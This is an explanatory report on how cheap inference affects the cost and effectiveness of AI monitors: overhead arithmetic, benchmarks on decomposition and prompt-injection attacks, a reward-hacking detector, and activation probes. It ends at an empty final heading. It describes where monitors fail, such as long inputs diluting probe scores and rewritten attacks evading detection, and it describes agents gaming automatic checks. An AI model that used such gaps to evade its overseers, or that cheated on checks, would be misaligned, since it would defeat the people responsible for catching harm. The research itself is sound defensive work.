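# Cheap inference as a resource for monitoring and controlling AI systems

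## Why falling prices matter for the oversight of AI systems

AI monitoring uses automated systems, often AI models themselves, to check what another AI model does while it works. Developers have turned to it as they deploy more agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code, sending messages or searching the web, with little human attention to each step. People cannot read everything that agents do, but other models can, and the price of using them has been falling fast. Lower prices also let developers run more agents, so the amount to monitor has grown as monitoring has become cheaper.

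### Tokens, inference and price at fixed capability

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Developers charge for it by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. The investment firm Bond cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost much less than output tokens, which it writes. For example, Anthropic lists its Claude Fable 5.2 model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

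List prices are a poor guide to how quickly AI is getting cheaper, because the models being sold keep changing. A developer can keep the price of its best model steady for a year while replacing the model twice. Researchers therefore track the price at fixed capability. They choose a level of performance, such as a score on a particular test, and calculate the lowest cost of reaching it with any model available at each date.

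The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In their example, OpenAI's o3, released in January 2025, could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

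The example is much steeper than the trend. A 13-fold annual fall would give about a 47-fold drop over eighteen months. The difference fits another Epoch finding, that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year at the start and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology eliminate it. If that pattern holds, a developer who needs a monitor with a certain ability would save a lot by waiting a year for the price to drop, but less by waiting a third year.

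The rate also depends on the test. Epoch found yearly falls of 7-fold to 10-fold on game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline is not always smooth. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). An earlier analysis, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and cites previous estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. None of these tests measures skill at spotting misbehaviour, so applying the figures to monitors means assuming that the cost of that skill falls at a similar rate.

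*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It compiles 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu's figures are also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

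Part of the gap between Epoch and Zhu probably arises because Epoch tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu covers a market in which many buyers choose more expensive options. Both matter for oversight. A developer can choose the cheapest model that works as a monitor, so monitoring costs may follow something like Epoch's curve. The cost of running an agent on long, open-ended work may be closer to Zhu's results for completed tasks.

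### What a monitor does

A monitor is any automated system that scores another model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions for signs of harm. The model being scored is called the watched model. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), effective monitoring can reveal mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A high score can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

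Developers can give a monitor several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists an agent's actions, outputs, neural activations (the numbers a network computes internally while producing an answer) and chain of thought (the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem). A monitor that reads the chain of thought may find a plan to misbehave before the agent acts on it, but it still misses some misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns that the opportunity to monitor chains of thought may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their choices affect it.

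A monitor can range from a tiny classifier to a model as large as the one it watches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to review either the agent's tool calls (its requests to run a program or use a service) and outputs, or its chain of thought, or both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to watch another. Some developers combine monitors of different sizes. OpenAI's internal system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with small classifiers that read activations, continues through a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and ends with human responders.

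Developers also choose when to check an agent's actions. Blocking monitoring checks an action before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the verdict. Asynchronous monitoring checks the action afterwards, which avoids the delay but means the developer can only limit the damage or learn from it. A commercial product can use both, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* illustrates. The system routes many flagged queries about biology or cybersecurity to a less capable model before the user gets an answer. Anthropic also keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so it can examine exchanges after they end.

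Coverage, recall and false-positive rate describe how well a monitor does. Suppose that agents at a company take 10,000 actions a day, all of similar length, and that 20 of them are harmful. The monitor reads 5,000 of the actions, a coverage of 50 percent, and 10 of those happen to be harmful. It flags 8 of the 10, so its recall, the share of harmful actions it flags among those it reads, is 80 percent. It also flags 50 of the 4,990 harmless actions it reads, a false-positive rate of about 1 percent.

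The company has caught only 8 of 20 harmful actions despite these seemingly good figures, because coverage and recall multiply. Only about one in seven of its 58 alerts is real. When harmful actions are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms, which a person or another system has to review. Reviewing alerts can therefore be expensive even when the monitor is very cheap to run.

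The strictest use of this kind of checking is in AI control, a field of research that assumes a capable model might misbehave, perhaps deliberately, and looks for ways to keep its use safe anyway. Generally, people and trusted models check the capable model's work. A trusted model is one that developers judge unlikely to work against them, often because it is too weak to do so effectively. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, the classifiers in these arrangements usually take an agent's prompt, actions, output or activations as input.

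### The cost of watching

Overhead is the cost of monitoring as a share of the cost of running the watched model. To derive it, suppose the watched model processes T tokens at an average price of w dollars each. Its bill is T × w. The monitor covers a share c of this activity and processes k tokens for every token it covers, at an average price of m dollars. Its bill is c × T × k × m. Dividing the monitor's bill by the watched model's gives

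overhead = c × k × (monitor price / watched-model price)

T cancels out, so a company that runs ten times as many agents pays ten times as much to monitor them but spends the same share of its budget on monitoring.

The least familiar of the remaining quantities, k, is close to 1 when the monitor reads a record once and returns a short verdict. It drops below 1 when the monitor sees only part of the record, such as the final output. It rises when the monitor is given long instructions or reasons before it decides. The extra computation can be worthwhile, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better at watching a strong agent when it used more computation per case.

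Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 reads 80,000 tokens and writes 10,000 to complete a task. At current list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the reading costs 64 cents and the writing 40 cents, for a total of $1.04. The monitor is Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for high-volume jobs such as classification. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Reading the whole 90,000-token record therefore costs 0.9 cents, and writing a 500-token verdict adds 0.025 cents. In the formula, c is 1 and k is just over 1, so the overhead is about 0.9 percent.

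The monitor's list price is 1/80 of the agent's, which alone would suggest an overhead of 1.25 percent. The overhead is lower because the agent generates a lot of expensive output, while the monitor mostly processes input.

The table below repeats the calculation for other pairs of models, with the same task and the same verdict. It uses list prices per million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation ($10 and $50 for Astra, $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna) and from an earlier Anthropic price list ($10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1, $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5).

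| Watched model | Monitor | Agent's bill | Monitor's bill | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.04 | $0.009 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | $1.30 | $0.009 | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.30 | $0.093 | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.04 | $0.74 | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.013 | $0.009 | 71% |

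All of these rows assume a single reading at the end of the task. Suppose instead that Haiku 5.5 has to clear each of twenty actions before the action takes effect, and rereads the whole record so far every time. If the record grows evenly, the monitor processes about 945,000 tokens of the record in total, k rises to more than 10, and the overhead on the Fable 5.2 agent goes from 0.9 percent to nearly 10 percent. Real bills would differ somewhat because developers give large discounts when a model rereads stored text. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for this, instead of the usual $8. The roughly tenfold increase still shows that how a developer uses a monitor can matter as much as the price of its tokens.

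### Both sides of the ratio

With prices falling 13-fold a year, oversight may soon cost next to nothing per token read, but it won't necessarily become a smaller share of the cost of running agents. If the monitor and the model it watches both become 13 times cheaper, that share stays the same. The developer can then monitor the same agents for a thirteenth of the money, or run 13 times as many agents and spend as much on monitoring as before.

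Over the past year, the price of small models has fallen faster than that of top models, which favours oversight. Between Anthropic's two price lists, the top model became 20 percent cheaper and the small model 90 percent cheaper, so the overhead in the table drops from 7.1 to 0.9 percent. OpenAI's prices moved the same way in July 2026, when *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced new prices of $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens for Luna and left those of Sol, the top model of that generation, unchanged.

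Developers probably put most of their efficiency gains into ability for their top models, keeping prices about the same, and pass more of the gains on to buyers of their cheapest models. Monitoring therefore has a low overhead when a cheap model checks a much more capable one, but this is useful only if the cheap model can detect what the capable one is doing wrong.

Monitoring costs more relative to the agent's own bill when the agent runs on a cheap model. Haiku 5.5 can monitor Fable 5.2 for under 1 percent of Fable 5.2's bill because it is 80 times cheaper. Anthropic's price list has no similarly cheaper model to monitor an agent that runs on Haiku 5.5, and a full reading by a second copy of Haiku 5.5 costs 71 percent of the agent's bill. Agents on cheaper models may come to make up most of the population. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the chips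 shipped through 2027 could run almost 2 billion agents on cheaper models, compared with 30 to 170 million on frontier models.

So falling prices do not by themselves favour oversight over deployment. It is still unclear whether developers can keep c high, keep k and the price of the monitor low, and still catch most of what goes wrong.

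## Having a cheaper model read every action

The simplest way to monitor an agent is to have a cheaper model read everything the agent does. The cost depends on the monitor's price and on how often it reads the same text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a formula for this cost and compares 17 versions of this setup on a shared set of trajectories.

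### From a record to an alarm

The developer first decides whether the monitor reads only the agent's latest message or the whole trajectory so far, including the user's requests and tool outputs. The developer also decides how often the monitor gives a verdict, for example after every message or only after the agent's messages.

The developer then writes the monitor's prompt. In one of the benchmark's prompts, the monitor receives the conversation so far, with a note that the final message is the agent's current action, and must rate from 1 to 10 how malicious that action is. It writes two or three sentences of reasoning and puts the score on the last line. With most models, Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores for each check.

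An alarm goes off when a score reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent's first four actions score 1.0, 1.4, 3.2 and 7.6. A threshold of 7 raises the alarm at the fourth action, and a threshold of 3 raises it at the third. A lower threshold catches more harm sooner, but more harmless trajectories also set off the alarm. Because a single high score is enough, a long harmless trajectory has many chances to cause a false alarm.

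Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to raise an alarm on at most 10 percent of harmless trajectories, and measured how many harmful ones it caught within that limit. Some monitors could not meet the limit. For instance, if a monitor gives the top score to 15 percent of harmless trajectories, its false-positive rate is at least 15 percent at any threshold that still lets it raise alarms.

### What it costs to check a trajectory

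The benchmark's formula adds up what the monitor reads and writes over all the checks in a trajectory:

cost = input price × (total tokens read over all checks) + output price × samples × (total tokens written over all checks)

"Samples" is the number of scores the monitor averages at each check. The formula counts reading only once per check, since the monitor can produce several scores from the same reading.

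Suppose an agent takes n steps and each step adds L tokens to its record. A monitor that reads only the latest step at each check reads n × L tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps doubles the total. A monitor that rereads the whole history at each check reads L tokens at the first check, 2L at the second and nL at the last, for a total of L × n × (n + 1) / 2. Doubling the number of steps then roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

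A record of 100 steps, each 900 tokens long, comes to 90,000 tokens, as in the earlier example. Claude Haiku 5.5 can read every step once for a total of 0.9 cents. If it rereads the history at every step, it reads 900 × 5,050 tokens, or about 4.5 million, which costs 45 cents. If the monitor also writes 100 tokens at each check, that adds half a cent to either total.

Caching makes it much cheaper to reread the history, because when a prompt begins with text the model has already processed and stored, that text is billed at a discount. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $0.125 per million tokens for storing text and $0.01 for rereading it, compared with $0.10 for uncached input. At each check, the monitor stores the 900 new tokens and reads the rest from the cache. Over 100 steps, storage costs 1.1 cents and rereading costs 4.5 cents, so the input bill falls from 45 cents to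 under 6.

The table includes the cost of the monitor's written verdicts but leaves out its instructions, which are short.

| How the monitor reads | Tokens read, 100 steps | Monitor's bill, 100 steps | Share of agent's bill | Monitor's bill, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step once | 90,000 | $0.014 | 0.6% | $0.03 |
| Whole history, no cache | 4.5 million | $0.46 | 21% | $6.84 |
| Whole history, cached | 4.5 million | $0.06 | 2.8% | $0.77 |

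The fourth column assumes an agent that runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and writes 10,000 of the 90,000 tokens itself. The agent, too, has to reread its history at every step, so it costs about $2.19 even with caching. Haiku 5.5 is 80 times cheaper than Fable 5.2 for new text but only 20 times cheaper for cached text, because Fable 5.2 gets a larger caching discount.

The last column shows the cost of monitoring a trajectory twice as long, at 200 steps. Without a cache, the cost rises 15-fold instead of fourfold, because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Caching does not avoid this surcharge, because cached text still counts towards prompt length. A developer could show the monitor only the most recent 100,000 tokens, but this might cut off an early step needed to understand a later one.

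Cached text expires after five minutes unless another request uses it, so if an agent waits ten minutes for a program to finish, the monitor's next request would be billed at full price for that text again. Anthropic sells one-hour storage for $0.20 per million tokens, which would add less than a cent to the 100-step example.

Checking less often is a simpler way to save money. A monitor that rereads the history after every tenth step reads 495,000 tokens and costs about 5 cents without caching, but up to nine actions can take effect before the monitor reads them.

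### What the extra reading buys

The benchmark covers two ways of getting an agent to do harm. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Pramod and colleagues took the requests and hidden instructions from existing test sets. They had Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model, write the agent's side of each conversation and make up the tool results.

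This produced about 6,200 transcripts. The decomposition part has 582 harmful transcripts, 583 harmless ones, and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated innocent requests mixed in. In the injection part, the agent obeys the hidden instruction in 1,881 transcripts and ignores it in 947. The remaining 1,644 are copies of harmful decomposition transcripts that end with the agent refusing to continue.

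The results for three monitors, all running on Gemma 4, show how much rereading helps. Each figure is a monitor's recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks | Injection attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 82% |
| The whole history, judging the overall intent of the tasks | 96% | Could not meet the limit |
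| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 99.7% |

A monitor that saw only the latest message missed about a fifth of decomposition attacks and about a fifth of injections. When it saw the history and judged the latest action, it missed 6 percent of decomposition attacks and almost no injections. At the prices above, with caching, that improvement costs about 5 cents per 100-step trajectory.

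The wording of the question put to the monitor mattered even more on injection attacks, and changing it adds no cost. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it. A monitor asked to judge the overall intent of the conversation reacted to the instruction either way and gave its top score to 63 percent of the harmless transcripts.

Using a smaller model as the monitor reduced recall less on decomposition attacks than on injections. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-judging monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, caught 78 percent of decomposition attacks and 46 percent of injections. The largest, with 27 billion, caught 95 percent of decomposition attacks and almost 100 percent of injections. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 96 percent of decomposition attacks and 97 percent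 of injections.

In a smaller trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 55 percent of decomposition attacks, though it ranked trajectories about as well as the other models did. It had given a 9 to so many harmless trajectories that only a threshold of 10 met the limit on false alarms. It also gave one whole-number score per check, while the open-weight models averaged five scores, so it had fewer possible thresholds. A cheap monitor can therefore distinguish harmful from harmless trajectories quite well and still be hard to set a threshold for.

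Longer reasoning improved detection little, if at all. The benchmark includes prompts that ask only for a probability and versions that ask for step-by-step reasoning first. Pramod and colleagues compared them using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On decomposition attacks, reasoning took 49 to 80 times as many output tokens with Gemma 4 and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it took 38 to 113 times as many and lowered AUC by 0.004 to 0.024.

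This conflicts with the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor improved when it used more computation per case. Qwen3.6 ran with its built-in reasoning mode off, which may explain part of the difference. Output can also cost more than input. The wordiest prompt, which asks the monitor to list hypotheses about the user's goal, produced about 52,600 tokens per trajectory on Qwen3.6. At Haiku 5.5's prices, those tokens would cost 2.6 cents, nearly three times as much as reading a 90,000-token record once.

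These recall figures depend on allowing false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless trajectories. For a company with 10,000 harmless trajectories a day, that means up to 1,000 false alarms. With a limit of 2 percent, Gemma 4 had no workable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and attack in the table. The monitors also flagged many conversations that were about to end well. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge its actions had already raised the alarm, usually in 28 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model.

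Pramod and colleagues also checked when the alarm came. They counted it as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. On decomposition attacks, even the best monitor running on Gemma 4 was well timed only half the time, and nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. Of 21 early alarms they examined, 18 were responses to preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. Many developers would want to know about such preparation, so the timing scores probably understate how useful these monitors are.

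A larger uncertainty is that one model, Gemma 4, wrote all the transcripts. The other monitors ranked the three approaches much as Gemma 4 did, which suggests that the results do not depend on a model recognising its own writing. But real agents using real tools may produce messier records, in which harmless work could look more suspicious.

### The price of a larger reader

Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for businesses, shows how much the choice of model can affect cost at scale. Its example is a hypothetical social media platform that checks 1 billion posts a month, each 100 characters long, for a total of 28.6 billion input tokens. The model flags 3 percent of the posts and writes 50 tokens about each flagged post, for a total of 1.5 billion output tokens. The monthly bill is $3,610 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $180,500 with Claude Opus 5.

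The ratio is exactly 50 because Opus 5 costs 50 times as much for both input and output. With the newer Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the bill would be $144,400. The guide does not compare how many bad posts each model would catch.

The estimate also counts only the text of the posts. Anthropic noted in an earlier version that the estimate assumes each prompt contains many posts, which can share one set of instructions. If the platform sent every post separately with 150 tokens of instructions, the instructions alone would add $15,000 to the Haiku bill at the full input price. Agents' actions are usually longer than social media posts, so instructions make up a smaller share of the cost of monitoring them.

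The cheap option has not always become cheaper. In 2025, Anthropic priced the same job at $2,590 with Claude Haiku 3, but the calculation used only a tenth of the input tokens, and the correct total was $9,025. At the list prices of the later Haiku 4.5, the job would cost $36,100, four times as much, presumably because Haiku 4.5 was a much more capable model.

Early attempts to filter all of a model's traffic had a much higher overhead than today's prices imply. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, were models trained to check users' prompts and the main model's replies for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. They added about 23 percent to the cost of running the main model, and a later version, Constitutional Classifiers++, reduced that overhead. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and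 colleagues, puts the overhead at about 25 percent when Claude 3.5 Haiku filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That figure suggests that Haiku cost about a quarter as much to run as Sonnet at the time. Haiku 5.5 now costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, so the same pairing would have an overhead of around 5 percent.

### Small specialised monitors

A developer can reduce the cost further by training a much smaller model just for monitoring. Cunningham and colleagues compared dedicated classifiers with estimated overheads from 0.6 to 25 percent. Such models need no long instructions and produce almost no output, but they detect only the kinds of harm they were trained on.

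The misuse benchmark shows how narrow that can be. It includes Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta that sorts text into categories of harmful content. With the same 10 percent limit on false alarms, Llama Guard 4 caught 83 percent of decomposition attacks but only 49 percent of injections. Replacing its categories with the benchmark's own list raised the share of injections caught to 52 percent. As Pramod and colleagues point out, none of the categories describes an assistant that acts on an instruction its user never gave.

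A far smaller monitor did well on a single kind of misbehaviour. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a 14-million-parameter model to spot reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's automatic check without doing the task properly. For example, an agent might copy the expected answers from the checking program. Training took 15 hours on a laptop.

The examples came from Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of agents' work on command-line tasks. Its creators had told agents to cheat, then used another model to remove mentions of this from the agents' messages. Belenky and colleagues found that a third of the cheating trajectories still revealed the instruction, and dropped them so that their monitor could not rely on it. That left 7,114 trajectories: 2,386 in which the agent cheated, 2,376 in which it was told to cheat but did not, and 2,352 in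 which it solved the task honestly without being told to cheat. They tested the monitor on tasks that did not appear in its training data.

The fairest comparison with a large model uses 442 test trajectories, about half of which involve cheating. Belenky and colleagues gave these to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the judging prompt published alongside the collection. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, GPT-5.4 caught 71 percent of the cheating and the small monitor caught 91 percent. The small monitor had the advantage of training on thousands of examples from the same collection, while GPT-5.4 had only its prompt. On a harder set of 690 trajectories, which added agents that had ignored the instruction to cheat, the small monitor caught 83 percent of the cheating.

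Belenky and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 costs about one cent per trajectory and their monitor about a ten-thousandth of a cent, a 10,000-fold difference. They did not measure the difference, and they give a range of 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. The estimate also compares a commercial price with the cost of a laptop's electricity, leaving out hardware and staff. A cheap general model would narrow the gap. Haiku 5.5 could read the same 10,000-token trajectory for a tenth of a cent, which is already negligible for an agent that costs a dollar or more to run. The tiny monitor makes more sense for someone who has to check many millions of short trajectories, as a developer might when training a model.

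The small monitor is cheap, but it has several gaps in what it can detect. It reads at most 4,096 tokens, a small part of a long agent record. It also relies heavily on what agents write about their own work. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text and left the commands and their results, recall on the larger test set fell from 83 to 9 percent. A second version, trained without the text, reached only 23 percent. Large models also lose accuracy without the text, but in tests by the collection's creators they still caught 44 percent. Changes in wording can also mislead the small monitor.

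It is also unclear how well the specialised model would recognise cheating that nobody had asked for, or cheating by agents other than the three models that produced its examples. To cover another kind of misbehaviour, a developer would probably have to collect and label thousands of new trajectories, whereas with a general model they could start by changing a sentence in the prompt.

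## Monitors that reuse the watched model's own computation

A cheap monitoring model such as Haiku 5.5 still has to process a record that the watched model has already processed. Whoever runs the watched model can avoid repeating most of this work, because the model's intermediate results already contain much of what a monitor needs. The extra computation is small even when the watched model is itself cheap. This matters most for agents that run on cheap models, because no much cheaper model is available to monitor them, and using a second copy of the same model would cost 71 percent of the agent's bill.

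### Reading activations instead of text

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers, usually thousands long, and passes an updated list to the next layer. These lists, called activations, reflect the meaning of the text as well as its wording, so a request to break into a server tends to produce different activations from a request for a bread recipe. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input.

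Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula for the simplest kind, a linear probe averaged over tokens:

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, x₁ is the activation for the first token at one chosen layer, x₂ is the activation for the second, and so on. The list w contains one weight for each number in an activation. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The probe gives every token a score and averages the scores.

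In a simplified example with three numbers per activation, w is (2, 1, 0.5) and the first token's activation is (0.5, −1, 2), so that token scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If the text has only one other token, which scores 3, the average is 2. The probe then adds a constant, b, and converts the total, z, into a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). If b is zero, the average of 2 becomes 0.88. The probe raises an alarm if this value exceeds a threshold.

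To find w and b, the developer runs texts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, saves the activations and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The trained probe takes very little compute to run. If an activation has 8,000 numbers, scoring a token takes about 16,000 multiplications and additions. A model that uses 30 billion parameters (learned weights) for each token performs roughly 60 billion such operations to process it, nearly four million times as many.

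### Short attacks in long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations at a middle layer while it processed the user's input, but did not check its replies. Harmful requests of this kind are hard to detect because they closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems. For instance, someone trying to prevent a breach like the one at the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may ask how the attackers got in.

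The averaged linear probe missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent in long prompts, which contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of mostly harmless code.

The failure comes from averaging the token scores. Suppose that each attack token scores 6, each harmless token scores −1, and an overall score above zero raises the alarm. In a 100-token prompt with 50 attack tokens, the average is 2.5. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same 50 attack tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, too low to raise the alarm. Taking the highest token score instead gives 6, however much code surrounds the attack.

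But a maximum is sensitive to stray high scores, and a longer text has more of them. One of the Gemini probes that used a maximum caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work averages the scores within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, a single token scoring 6 among harmless ones gives a window average of −0.3, which raises no alarm, while an attack of 50 tokens still gives 6. The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token within a window.

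Cunningham and colleagues had already met the problem at Anthropic. Their solution was a running average, updated at each token:

new average = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous average

The probe's final score is the highest value this average reaches. Half the weight always falls on the latest token, so one very high score can still push the average over the threshold. That may be why the probe raised so many false alarms on Gemini. It missed only 2 percent of long attacks, but it flagged 14 percent of long harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmless conversations in which the user discussed security over several turns.

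The table compares four of the probes with Gemini models that were prompted for a verdict on the text. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. The overall error combines nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
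| Linear probe, average | 99% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 2% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, but training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained on long prompts reached an overall error of 2.4 percent, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best result. The choice of design reduced the error over 13 times as much as choosing the best starting point typically did.

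### Low cost and determined attackers

The selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in overall error, and its cost was more than 10,000 times lower than a language-model classifier's. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the best monitors is uncertain. The probe did better on some tests, such as short harmless security questions, of which it flagged 7 percent and Flash flagged 14 percent. It did worse on attacks that build up over several turns, missing 26 percent while Flash missed 14 percent. Using the two together gave a lower error than using either alone. Google has since used the findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini.

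The probe did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, had rewritten to disguise them. It missed 42 percent of these, twice the share that Flash missed. This was a fairly mild test, since Pro rewrote each attack only once and did not use the probe's classifications to improve it. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite work arguing that a large reduction may be impossible.

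Anthropic's probes, however, held up well when testers tried to defeat them, according to a LessWrong review, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. These probes read all the model's layers and judge the user's input together with the reply. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmful requests probably stand out more from ordinary work than they do in computer security. Developers therefore cannot assume that a probe design that resists attack in one field will resist it in another.

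Savings also depend on what the probe replaces. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, said in October 2026 that its monitors had cut the cost of checking a million exchanges from about $200,000 to $185. The original cost was about 20 cents an exchange, which would buy 2 million tokens of reading by Haiku 5.5 at list price, so Goodfire must be comparing its monitors with a much more expensive method. For $185, Haiku 5.5 could read about 1,850 tokens of each exchange. A cheap text reader may therefore cost about as much as Goodfire's monitors for short conversations, but the probe's advantage grows with the length of the record.

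Storing activations takes far more resources than scoring them. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, to train a tool that breaks them into interpretable features. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes a token. At that rate, one layer's activations for a 90,000-token agent record would take up about a gigabyte, while the record's text would take up less than a megabyte.

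A probe that runs alongside the model avoids this, because the developer can keep the score and discard the activations. But the developer may later discover a new kind of misuse and want to search last month's traffic for it. A text monitor can do this by reading the stored records with a changed prompt. To use a new probe, the developer has to run the watched model over those records again, unless it kept the activations.

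### Retraining part of the watched model

A monitor can also reuse most of the watched model and retrain the rest, which is a middle option between a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues copied the last layer of a large model and trained the copy to classify content as harmful or not, while the original last layer still produced replies to users. Both shared the computation in the layers below, so the classifier added only about one layer's worth of computation. Training the whole model to do both jobs would have risked changing how it behaved towards users, and would have made the classifier harder to update.

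They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on disguised questions, some in disguises that had not appeared in training, and on about 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used in earlier tests to get harmful replies from a model. To compare the methods, they averaged the share of harmful prompts each one caught at false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, giving extra weight to the lower rates.

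With one retrained layer, the shared model did about as well as a separate classifier that would add 25 percent to the computation needed to run the watched model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The running-average probe did better than a separate classifier with a 2 percent overhead but worse than one with 9 percent. The averaged probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which had a 0.6 percent overhead. A small classifier trained for longer might have narrowed these gaps.

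Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead of the retrained layer at 4.25 percent and of the running-average probe at 0.1 percent. Both numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. They also did not test the methods against people trying to defeat them. The human attackers had been working against other models and did not know about these classifiers.

When a developer wants to block a harmful reply, a monitor's speed can matter as much as the amount of computation it uses. A probe on the user's prompt finishes when the model finishes processing the prompt, so it adds no delay. The retrained layer adds a short delay at that stage. Both can check the model's reply while the model is generating it, whereas a separate classifier starts at least one step behind.

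### Asking the watched model for a verdict

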